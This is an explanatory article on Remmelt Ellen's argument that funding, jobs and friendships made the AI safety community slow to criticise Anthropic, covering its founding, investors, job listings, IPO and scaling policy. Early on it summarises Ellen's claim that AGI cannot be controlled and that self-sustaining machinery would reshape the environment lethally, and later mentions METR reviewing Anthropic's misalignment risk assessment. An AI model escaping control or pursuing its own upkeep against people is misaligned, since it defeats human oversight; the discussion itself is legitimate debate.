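# Remmelt Ellen's critique of the AI safety community's deference to Anthropic

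## Remmelt Ellen, Anthropic and the people who backed it

Remmelt Ellen co-organises AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams work on AI safety projects, mostly online. Since 2023 Ellen has argued that people who worry about AI helped to build Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, and then failed to hold it to account. Most of the argument has taken place on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites where many of the people Ellen criticises also write.

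Those people make up what participants in this debate call the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders, career advisers and forum writers who work on severe risks from advanced AI. Much of its money and staff comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers. Ellen accuses the community of deference, which here means judging a company more gently, or criticising it less, than others that act the same way.

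Whether Anthropic behaved badly is a separate question from whether conflicts of interest (financial, career or personal stakes that could bias someone's judgement) made others slow to criticise it. People can be biased in favour of a company even if it behaves well.

### Ellen's work and outlook

Ellen started out inside the movement, writing on the EA Forum in 2017 about building EA in the Netherlands. In February 2018, Ellen posted a proposal for the first camp. Ellen says on the funding site Manifund that they helped launch that camp and now coordinate the programme with Robert Kralisch. Ellen's part is the "Stop/Pause" area, for projects that aim to halt or pause AI development.

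That focus follows from a belief that most AI safety researchers do not share. Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, asked whether controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the thinking work people do) is an unsolved problem or an unsolvable one. Ellen worries about machinery that learns and can sustain itself. Its actions change the world, those changes feed back into the machinery, and Ellen holds that no method exists to contain the effects safely. Once such machinery starts to scale itself up, Ellen expects it to drift towards changing the environment in ways that it needs for its own upkeep and that people could not survive. In August 2024, *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI* (Ellen, 2024) answered the earlier question by calling the problem intractable. The post described safety researchers as chasing after companies in "a losing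 game", and complained of billionaires who sympathise with the cause and fund companies to start up "safely".

If nobody can make AGI safe, no amount of safety research at a company can make up for bringing AGI closer. A reader who rejects that premise has less reason to accept Ellen's verdict on Anthropic. Even the organisers of AI Safety Camp disagreed about the premise. In the comments on Ellen and Linsefors (2024), *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Ellen's co-organiser explained that the two of them had split the previous camp into separate streams because their beliefs about AI risk differed. The co-organiser was still trying to understand why Ellen thinks alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people intend) is impossible for AGI.

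Ellen has also supported Stop AI, a protest group that Goldman (2026) counts among the "anti-AI groups" in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. In October 2024 Ellen posted an explanation of why the group was barricading OpenAI, and in December 2025 shared an article from *The Atlantic* about a core organiser who had broken a commitment to non-violence and left the group.

Ellen's other hope for slowing AI is a financial crash. In an October 2024 post, Ellen called a crash the best bet for restricting AI, and in April 2025 offered to stake $25,000 on one at odds of 1 to 7. A May 2025 post announced an agreed bet.

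Ellen, who posts on the EA Forum as Remmelt, has a profile note there about leaving the EA movement because of "overreaches". Ellen lists technocratic projects with ruinous downside risks, a philosophy that puts influencing outcomes ahead of letting people choose together, and a culture that spreads both without listening well. Ellen therefore writes as a former insider who wants AI development stopped. The posts are not neutral, and Ellen warns readers that the long post of September 2025 is "not a balanced analysis".

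### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. Its founders had worked at OpenAI, and two of them, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, became chief executive and president. Members of the team had worked on GPT-3, the large language model that came before ChatGPT, and on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, training data and the computing power used to train it.

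Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after a bitter dispute with its leaders. People at Anthropic later described it as a disagreement over safety. The journalist Karen Hao, whose book Ellen draws on heavily, accepts this but adds that the split was also about power, because Dario Amodei wanted more control over how AI develops.

The new company justified its existence on the grounds of "safety first". It reasoned that researchers need powerful models to find out how such models go wrong, and that it is better for careful people to build them. In March 2023 the company said it generally did not publish its capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more able rather than safer) because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public.

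In the "race to the top" that Dario Amodei described, Anthropic would bind itself to safeguards and still compete in the market. He argued that this would put pressure on other companies to make similar commitments, and that binding regulation might follow. The main instrument was the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic first published in September 2023. The policy is voluntary and calls for stronger safeguards on stronger models. For the plan to work, Anthropic had to stay near the front of the field, which takes a great deal of money and many good engineers. Ellen thinks the plan failed to achieve its own aims.

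### The early money

A good part of Anthropic's first funding came from people who also fund AI safety. Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million on 28 May, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, who made a fortune from Facebook shares; the Center for Emerging Risk Research; and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The announcement doesn't give individual sums. According to Ellen, Moskovitz invested on the advice of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

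Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work, and Moskovitz is its main backer. Benjamin Todd of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Moskovitz's foundation through Open Philanthropy, and that many organisations got about 80% of their budget this way. Researchers at those organisations therefore depended on the fortune of an early Anthropic investor, which is a formal conflict of interest whether or not anyone acted on it.

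Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of EA's largest donors, led the second round about a year after the first. Anthropic said the round raised $580 million and again named Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the investors, this time along with Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh from Bankman-Fried's circle. FTX supplied $500 million of it, the largest of the early investments, in exchange for non-voting shares. FTX collapsed in November 2022.

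After that, the safety community's share of the funding shrank quickly. By September 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion, more than eleven times the first two rounds combined. The early backers' money mattered because it came when Anthropic had little to sell and was still small, with around 40 people at the time of the second round.

### Shared staff, trustees and job listings

Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, joined Anthropic in January 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Before Anthropic was founded, Dario Amodei lived in a group house with Karnofsky and the researcher Paul Christiano, while he and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei was also the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, an EA promise to give away part of one's income.

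EA organisations also have links to Anthropic's governance. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is entitled to appoint a majority of the company's board, and is meant to protect the company's mission from shareholder pressure. In 2025 its trustees included Zach Robinson, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of the EA-linked charity evaluator GiveWell. A third, Kanika Bahl, ran a charity that GiveWell had long funded.

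Anthropic's leaders tend to play this down. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that she did not identify with the term effective altruism, which seemed to her a bit outdated. An Anthropic employee who does identify with it wrote on the EA Forum that such quotes are misleading on their own, and that the company is far more "EA-flavored" than almost any other large firm, though far less so than actual EA organisations. Judging from the list above, that description seems about right.

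Open Philanthropy staff continued to move to Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy at the beginning of 2019 and later led the team that investigated its basic assumptions about AI. In mid-November 2025 he started at Anthropic, where his job is to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith judged the company a net good in expectation, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He wrote that Anthropic equity might make him less inclined to push for things that hurt the company commercially, so he planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the company's communications staff informally updated about planned writing on AI.

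Ellen has also criticised 80,000 Hours, a charity with roots in EA, over its job board, which has carried vacancies at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Ellen, 2024) made public the complaints that Ellen had sent to the charity privately in May 2023. 80,000 Hours presented the vacancies as "handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems. The Anthropic roles that Ellen flagged included two whose descriptions have little to do with safety: a technical product manager, who would prototype products and services for users, and a "Prompt Engineer and Librarian", who would document best practices for tasks that matter to customers.

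Ellen asked for a warning next to such jobs, guessing that at least half of the board's readers knew little about the companies' history. The charity removed one listing, for a software engineer at OpenAI, and kept most of the rest. It justified this in the replies to the 2024 post by saying that a job at a leading AI company, even one outside safety, can be the best career step for some readers. By September 2025, a reader had pointed out that the board now limited its Anthropic listings to roles at least vaguely related to safety or alignment, and Ellen added a footnote saying so.

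### The public offering and the founders' pledges

Ellen's main posts all date from when Anthropic was a private company. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating the record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion. The shares closed the first day at just over $97, up 17% on the offer price, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

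Employees, many of whom come from the AI safety community, are starting to turn their paper wealth into money. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina (2026) in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*. Many must wait until spring 2027 to sell or give away most of their shares.

The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. In October 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued their combined holdings at about $99 billion at the latest private price. By Pollard's figures, the pledge alone was worth $112 billion at the offer price four weeks later. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and offers to match employees' donations at up to 3 to 1.

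These sums are not guaranteed. Anthropic describes the founders' pledge in its filing as voluntary and revocable, and Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the share price will limit how much is given. The pledge also doesn't reserve the money for AI safety, and charities working on global health and animal welfare hope to receive some of it too. Still, the founders' pledge already looked to be worth $37.8 billion in spring 2026, nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever given away. By late 2026, AI safety groups were hoping for funding from the shareholders of Anthropic, a company that AI safety donors had been funding in 2021.

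### Ellen's posts in order

- **May 2023.** Ellen emails staff at 80,000 Hours about the job listings. One message carries the date 16 May. The emails stay private for nine months.
- **5 July 2023.** A short post on the EA Forum asks what the safety community's funding of AI companies led to. It lists the early investments in Anthropic beside older support for DeepMind and OpenAI.
- **7 February 2024.** *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues against taking safety jobs at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. One of its reasons is safety-washing, the use of safety work or safety talk to make risky development look responsible. Ellen publishes the 2023 emails in the comments.
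- **1 September 2025.** "Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists" appears on both forums. It is the fullest version of the case, at 42 minutes' reading time on LessWrong. A "moderate accelerationist", in Ellen's usage, is someone who in effect speeds up AI while giving safety reasons for doing so.
- **5 September 2025.** Ellen shares news of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. In the posts that follow on LessWrong, up to April 2026, Remmelt turns to the AI bubble, Stop AI and the trustworthiness of OpenAI's leaders, and no title mentions Anthropic again.

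## Ellen's argument that money, jobs and friendships soften criticism of Anthropic

Ellen makes this argument piecemeal, in the February 2024 post, the emails to 80,000 Hours and replies to commenters. Together, the pieces amount to a claim that investing in Anthropic, working in its industry and trusting its founders each make people slower to criticise it. The long September 2025 post is mostly about five courses of action that Anthropic's founders took, though Ellen opens it by complaining that the community is not judging Anthropic by its original reason for existing, and ends by asking how the community could get better at holding leaders to account.

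### Money

Ellen made the point about money most directly to Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, in the comments under the 2025 post. Ellen wrote that investing in an AI company can look like an endorsement and can make it "socially harder later to speak out." Ellen suggested that investors with doubts about a start-up publish them before investing, so that engineers thinking of joining would know what to watch for.

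Tallinn agreed, saying that the signal of approval had made him hesitate at the time and that he had discussed it with two prominent figures in AI safety. He didn't say whether the investment had since kept him quiet about anything.

Tallinn defended his investment by arguing that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. Without him, he said, venture capital firms would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better valuation. He described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He can give more when he is richer, and he thinks the giving matters most if AI moves fast. Ellen accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capital anyway. Tallinn conceded that safety-minded investors may have helped with early recruiting, though he wasn't sure.

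All this answers a different criticism, that Tallinn's money sped up AI. An investment can bias an investor even if it made no difference to the company.

Tallinn's giving is better evidence on bias, because he would be unlikely to fund groups that try to restrict unsafe AI development if his stake in Anthropic entirely determined his judgment. Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the channels for his philanthropy, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Ellen credits these grants in particular with supporting such groups, though he calls Tallinn's stated priorities for this work too soft.

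Wei Dai, a long-time LessWrong writer, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly because he didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans or take part in work that he thought increased the risk from AI. Another important reason was to avoid "becoming biased in favor of Anthropic in my thoughts and speech". This is the closest anyone in the exchange came to a first-hand account of the effect Ellen describes. But Dai was explaining what he feared would happen to him, so his comment doesn't show whether investing biased the people who did invest.

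A reader new to the field said they had heard a few people complain that Open Philanthropy made it harder to advocate publicly for AI safety policies, because of worries about the effect on Anthropic. Ellen asked whether anyone could share specific experiences or cases, but nobody in the thread did.

### Jobs

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* gives four reasons against taking safety jobs at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic:

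- **Complexity.** Safety researchers try to invent general ways to contain models while other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. Ellen thinks the researchers can't catch up.
- **Entanglement with capabilities.** Techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help to turn them into products, and research on dangerous abilities can inspire others to build them.
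- **Competitive pressure.** Managers can move staff onto work they never signed up for, and fire those who refuse.
- **Safety-washing.** Looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win customers.

Most of this discussion concerns the work's effects on the world. Only one line, in the part on competitive pressure, addresses judgement. Ellen writes there that long hours among colleagues "paid like you are" are bad for keeping one's bearings on safety. In the footnote's example, a safety researcher at an AI company offered to read Ellen's outline of why AGI can't be controlled, asked for a reminder, got one and never wrote back. This is thin evidence of bias, because Ellen concluded that the researcher was too busy.

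In the 2023 emails, Ellen extended the worry to career advice. 80,000 Hours had published a collection of anonymous experts' views on working on AI capabilities. On 16 May 2023, Ellen suggested that the charity reconsider whether to trust such advice, particularly from "nerdy researchers paid/funded by corporate tech". Ellen had a point, because readers can't easily check who pays anonymous experts, but Ellen did not identify any advice that an employer's money had distorted.

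Benjamin Hilton, replying for 80,000 Hours, defended jobs at AI companies as good career steps for some people and said the charity listed only roles that fitted its long article on the subject. In that article, the charity urges readers to take "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm. Ellen asked how many people read it before clicking through to apply, and proposed linking to its section on reducing the downsides just above the button on each listing. Ellen also objected to the article's advice that a job at a top company brings impressive connections, which Ellen saw as a plan to gain prestige now and improve things later.

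The reader who corrected Ellen in September 2025 about the board's Anthropic roles was Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research. Shlegeris partly agreed with Ellen, adding that some of those roles, such as one fine-tuning models for alignment, could plausibly improve outcomes only by making Anthropic more powerful.

Ellen wanted 80,000 Hours to change its position publicly. Ellen argued that if EA organisations stopped recommending these jobs and explained why, a whole community would notice that the companies had broken their side of the bargain. In Ellen's view, those organisations had instead spent years praising the companies' leaders.

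Ellen also wondered why no employee had blown the whistle. One reader answered that there was nothing to reveal, since everybody knows these companies are trying to build AGI and current models were not yet dangerous. The staff's silence is as consistent with that explanation as with Ellen's. At least one employee did speak out. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon said Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were in a race to get there first. He said this publicly as he was leaving, so his case isn't evidence of how freely people speak while they still work there.

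### Trust in founders

In the 2025 post, Ellen describes a cycle that has run roughly three times. Founders voice concern about safety, attract worried engineers and early money, and then come to depend on a giant technology company.

Peter Thiel made the first major investment in DeepMind after the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced him to the company. Tallinn later took a stake of about 1%, and then Google bought DeepMind. Sam Altman and Elon Musk distrusted DeepMind under Google, so they started OpenAI, which received $30 million on Holden Karnofsky's advice and later took money from Microsoft. The Amodeis came to distrust OpenAI and left to found Anthropic. Safety-minded billionaires backed Anthropic first, and Amazon followed.

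Ellen calls this a principal-agent problem, meaning that the people who give support can't easily see what the people they support are doing. The community trusts one set of founders for years, then moves its trust to the next set when dishonesty comes to light.

Ellen, too, had thought of Dario Amodei for years as a safety researcher, and was surprised to learn from Karen Hao's book how large a part he played in scaling up GPT. Ellen writes that if "accelerationists at Meta" had done that scaling, everyone would have seen that it was reckless, but that people found it hard to know what to think because safety researchers did it. This is the closest the post comes to accusing the community of a double standard, but it rests on a thought experiment.

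Three cases involving many of the same people are weak evidence of a pattern. The cycle also implies that the community eventually turns against companies it once backed, as it did with OpenAI, and Ellen thinks trust in Anthropic is already waning. At most, the pattern supports the charge that the community is slow to criticize these companies.

### Like conduct, like treatment?

The whole argument works only if the ties exist, people judge Anthropic more gently than other companies that behave the same way, and the ties are the reason.

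The ties are easy to establish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI safety researchers in the Bay Area typically have close friends, colleagues and lovers at the leading AI companies. Its sources generally thought people handled this in good faith, but it found that the overlap at least creates "the appearance of conflicts of interest". Transformer published the piece even though its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

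It is harder to show that people judge Anthropic more gently. The 80,000 Hours job board offers a fairly clean comparison, because one organisation had to decide how to treat two companies.

When Ellen complained in May 2023, the 80,000 Hours job board listed two Anthropic roles with little connection to safety, but it also listed an IT support engineer and a full-stack software engineer at OpenAI. 80,000 Hours removed only the software job, because the role looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advert. One removal isn't enough to show favouritism, and the board otherwise treated the two companies much alike.

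Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that 80,000 Hours should stop listing OpenAI jobs altogether. Raemon thought the job board shouldn't advertise Anthropic jobs either, but found that case "somewhat less clear". The complaints against OpenAI were that it had promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team and delivered far less, that it had used secret agreements to stop former staff from criticising it, and that Altman had misled its board of directors.

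The job board's manager replied that 80,000 Hours had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety. The board now listed only information security and direct safety jobs at OpenAI. Listings for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all linked to the charity's article about working at an AI company. Ellen had asked for something close to this five months earlier. The manager also said that a listing was not an endorsement of the employer.

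The job board became stricter with OpenAI, and by Shlegeris's description its filter for Anthropic in 2025 still sounds looser. But 80,000 Hours tightened the OpenAI listings after a run of scandals that had no known equivalent at Anthropic, and a fair judge would also have treated the two companies differently. One commenter warned against taking much comfort from Anthropic's cleaner record, since a year earlier hardly anyone had known about most of OpenAI's problems either. Still, this comparison doesn't prove the charge of deference.

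### Bias or honest agreement

Even if the community does go easier on Anthropic, these ties may not be the reason. People who think its plan is sensible are more likely to invest in it, work there and befriend its staff, but they would also defend it without any of those ties. Friends of Anthropic's leaders may also know more about them. One commenter under the 2025 post criticised the company's governance at length but still called it the best-managed company trying to build AGI. The commenter said this view of its executives came partly from "connections and private knowledge". Outsiders can't tell how much of it reflects knowledge rather than loyalty.

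The EA writer Michael Dickens has made a charge against Open Philanthropy much like Ellen's. He pointed to Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic and to friendships between senior people at the two organisations, and suggested that friendship is often a bigger conflict of interest than money. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, broadly agreed that Open Philanthropy had become untrustworthy on AI safety, but warned that much of his comment was speculation. He thought it had stopped minding criticism of OpenAI after relations broke down, but that criticising Anthropic was still "slightly risky", especially for anyone who said the company should stop.

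That is some evidence of a double standard. But Habryka attributed most of the funder's caution to fear of bad publicity and Moskovitz's politics, and only a small part to Anthropic. Another commenter had seen Open Philanthropy try to block people from explaining AI risks to policymakers because, as the commenter understood it, Open Philanthropy thought those people were too inexperienced. This is the closest example to the kind of case Ellen asked for, but it doesn't involve Anthropic.

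Some of the best evidence for a social effect comes from people close to Anthropic. One commenter recalled asking several Anthropic employees at a happy hour about a reported policy of not pushing the AI frontier. They agreed that it was odd and the conversation moved on, and the commenter later regretted not pursuing it. The softening was temporary, since the commenter had also written a critical document for Anthropic's staff and published part of it under Ellen's post.

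A similar dispute followed when Carlsmith announced his move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. A reader asked why someone who would help shape Claude's character was comfortable taking equity, when a finding that a model was unsafe could cost him a lot of money. Carlsmith had raised this conflict of interest himself in his post. He planned to accept the equity for now and keep reviewing the decision, because he wanted the money for donations and for his own security and freedom.

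Another Anthropic employee said they hardly thought about their equity when they argued internally for costly measures. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee thought that friends and colleagues distort judgement far more than equity does. Ellen had made a similar point about working long hours among similarly paid colleagues.

The employee also said, in a point Ellen might have used, that colleagues who together held far more equity planned to give to the same causes, so owning shares added little to the employee's wish for Anthropic to do well. The employee guessed that most people reading the comment were "in a similar boat". If so, the conflict of interest extends to anyone who hopes Anthropic money will fund work they care about, and since the public offering that includes many people.

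Comparing what people said about Anthropic before and after they acquired a stake would help test Ellen's argument, as would comparing people who hold the same views on AI risk and differ only in their ties to the company. Nobody in these exchanges has made either comparison. Criticism that people decide not to write leaves no record, so the lack of examples weakens Ellen's argument less than it would most others.

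### Criticism from people with ties

Plenty of criticism of Anthropic does get written. Mowshowitz (2026), one of the most widely read writers in this community, praised the company's bold stands in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and called its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He also judged that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

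METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, is a harder case because Anthropic relies on it as an outside check. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised evaluators such as METR access to the company similar to an employee's. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered with a flat no. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered conflicted.

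A month later METR published a review of one section of the company's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access to information that the company later described for independent evaluators. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

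METR published two more pieces on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This counts against any simple version of Ellen's argument, because METR has close social ties to AI companies and still published an unwelcome conclusion about Anthropic.

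Anthropic's control over the evidence may limit METR more than friendship does. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and state its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check those conclusions against the redacted evidence.

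## Ellen's charges about what Anthropic and its founders did

Ellen wrote the September 2025 post as a "countercase" to the arguments Anthropic's staff make for their own work. It leaves out nuances and good things the company has done, which Ellen admits "feels unfair".

The post covers five courses of action. Ellen thinks the first two, scaling GPT at OpenAI and then founding a competitor, brought powerful AI so much closer that nothing done later could make up for it. The other three are lobbying against strict rules, working for the military, and campaigning on risks that are cheap to address. Ellen says the last two will matter less to readers who don't think safety starts with protecting people alive now.

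Ellen fixed some mistakes that readers caught, and the corrections don't change the argument much. Tallinn pointed out that FTX had invested in Anthropic's second round, not its first, and that he himself had invested in DeepMind after its first round. Ellen had also undercounted the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and had written that new technologies "can be banned" when the evidence showed only that some had been.

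### Scaling GPT at OpenAI

Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In Karen Hao's account, he argued that OpenAI should scale its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia chips, at a time when a few dozen counted as large-scale. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once, while some colleagues preferred smaller steps.

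An Anthropic employee replied that Hao isn't a reliable source on Anthropic, without saying what she got wrong. But part of the charge doesn't depend on her. Four of Anthropic's seven co-founders co-wrote the January 2020 paper on scaling laws, and one of them, Tom Brown, is first author on the GPT-3 paper. In Ellen's view, publishing this work showed competitors how to catch up.

Ellen dates the GPT-3 paper to December 2020, when it appeared at a conference. OpenAI had posted it in May, before offering the model to customers in June. The correct date slightly strengthens Ellen's case, because it means competitors had the method earlier. The models also grew faster than Ellen says. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and two years later GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many.

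Ellen then disputes three defences of the scaling. One is that somebody else would have done it anyway. Ellen answers that Google's leaders refused to invest heavily in large language models until ChatGPT frightened them, and that Chinese companies waited too. Ellen adds that OpenAI might have run short of computing power without GPT-2, because Bill Gates doubted Microsoft's planned $1 billion investment until researchers showed him an enlarged version of the model. Ellen guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

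Ellen overstates some of this. He writes that only Amodei's circle was massively scaling these models on scraped text, and that Google held back from training on copyrighted text. But in October 2019 Google published T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on text scraped from the web, and in February 2020 Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters. Both were much larger than OpenAI's GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion. Ellen could answer that GPT-2 had spurred the other companies on. His point about money is stronger, since Hao found that nobody else spent on OpenAI's scale until ChatGPT had shown there was a market. Larger models would have come without Amodei's circle, but probably more slowly.

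The second defence is that careful people should scale first and then take the time to make the models safe. This plan relied on OpenAI holding its models back, but OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 within weeks of publishing the paper. Amodei apparently felt that Sam Altman had misled him. Ellen adds that the main safety technique from this period, training models on human feedback, also made the models good enough to sell. Ellen thinks companies would have had to make their products behave acceptably anyway, because customers and regulators would have demanded it.

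### The hardware overhang

The third defence, that scaling early makes progress more gradual, is harder to settle. If chips keep improving whether or not anyone trains large models, a field that waits five years will have a large stock of unused computing power, called a hardware overhang, and can jump from small models to enormous ones almost at once. Scaling early uses up that stock. Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, thought in hindsight that the effect was real. He guessed that it outweighed all the extra direct work the safety community would have done if AI had moved more slowly.

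Ellen replies that chips don't improve independently of AI. When OpenAI used more chips, Microsoft built more data centres and Nvidia expanded production. Altman, who had also argued for short timelines and a slow take-off, later asked the United Arab Emirates to invest heavily in new chip factories. Ellen takes this as a sign that someone racing ahead can use the overhang argument just as easily as someone being careful.

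A reader who defended the argument in the comments agreed that GPT-3 had sped up AI development with no direct safety benefit. The reader still thought it better that GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out early, because if companies had started scaling later, on better chips, progress would have been faster and left less time to study systems just short of AGI. Ellen asked how the reader accounted for the chip investment that followed ChatGPT, and admitted, "I frankly don't know how to model this". The reader accepted that the boom had advanced AI chips but still thought a later start would have meant faster progress.

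Ellen and the reader disagreed about how much of today's computing power would exist without demand from AI, which neither had estimated. The reader is right that delay builds up an overhang if most of it would exist anyway, but if little of it would, delaying AI mostly delays the chips too. The boom in AI data centres since ChatGPT suggests that AI demand accounts for much of it, which favours Ellen, but chips were improving quickly before anyone trained a large language model on them.

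### Competing with OpenAI

In April 2023, *TechCrunch* reported that Anthropic had pitched investors on "Claude-Next", a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day, which would cost $1 billion over 18 months. Anthropic's founders could instead have used their new company to study models without racing. Ellen was angry that the safety community had to learn of the plan from a leak.

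Anthropic expected to use about 10^25 calculations to train the model, which *TechCrunch* described as orders of magnitude beyond the biggest existing models. The leap was smaller than that suggests, since outside estimates were that GPT-4, released a month earlier, had used around twice as many. But Anthropic also predicted in its pitch that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch, which is an argument for racing regardless of the model's size.

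People disagree about whether Anthropic had promised to stay out of such a race. Moskovitz believed that it had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern spoke to Amodei in October 2022 and came away with a similar impression, that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to go first. Its first two Claude models fit that description.

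Raymond Arnold, who posts on LessWrong as Raemon, was the commenter who had asked Anthropic employees about this at a happy hour. Some told him that it had never been an explicit commitment, only roughly what the company was trying to do at the time. Arnold set out six possible explanations:

- Moskovitz and Gwern read too much into what Amodei said.
- Amodei communicated poorly.
- He changed his mind.
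- He chose vague words that would reassure a major backer without committing him.
- He lied to both of them.
- He was confusing himself.

Arnold thought even poor communication was serious from somebody raising huge sums to build dangerous technology. He also thought people had reason to be more sceptical of Amodei's other reassurances, whichever explanation was right.

The written record doesn't contain the promise. In March 2023 Anthropic said it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and that it had started offering Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models narrowed. A reader could reasonably infer that Anthropic would not release anything too far ahead of other public models. Two people got the same impression from Amodei, which is decent evidence that he encouraged it, though both accounts are recollections.

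Ellen grants that Anthropic's releases up to 2025 were no major advance on the state of the art and perhaps kept to the letter of its early statements, but objects to their direction. Anthropic sold models that could write code on large projects, and in October 2024 it released a tool that let Claude operate a computer. Ellen guesses that safety researchers a decade earlier would have warned against building such systems.

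Ellen also wrote that the idea of current models working as autonomous agents was "way overhyped". That judgement now looks wrong, because by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. But if agents work, building them was more consequential than Ellen thought, which strengthens the worry about Anthropic's direction.

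Amodei now accepts part of the mechanism behind the first two charges. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that leading the field lets Anthropic pull other companies towards safer practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the company's record justifies the trade-off, while Ellen thinks it was never worth making.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

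Ellen's third charge is that Anthropic lobbied for rules that required little of it, beginning with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties safeguards to levels of model capability. Ellen objects that the policy focuses on models directly causing a catastrophe, and that Anthropic invented a new framework when good ones already existed. Aviation regulators, for instance, certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, but AI companies sell a model for almost any use, so nobody can test it that way.

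Christiano defended these policies in 2023, soon after joining Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He thought they were no substitute for regulation but would make good regulation more likely. He was at least partly right. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, and say in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that these served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Ellen's fear that the policies would distract governments from doing more is harder to check.

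Ellen was right, however, that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked. In 2023, the company committed to defining its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025, it treated Claude Opus 4 as a third-level model without having publicly defined the fourth, and a spokesperson called the earlier policy outdated. According to Anthropic's (2026) change log, the company also narrowed the third level's security standard that month so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

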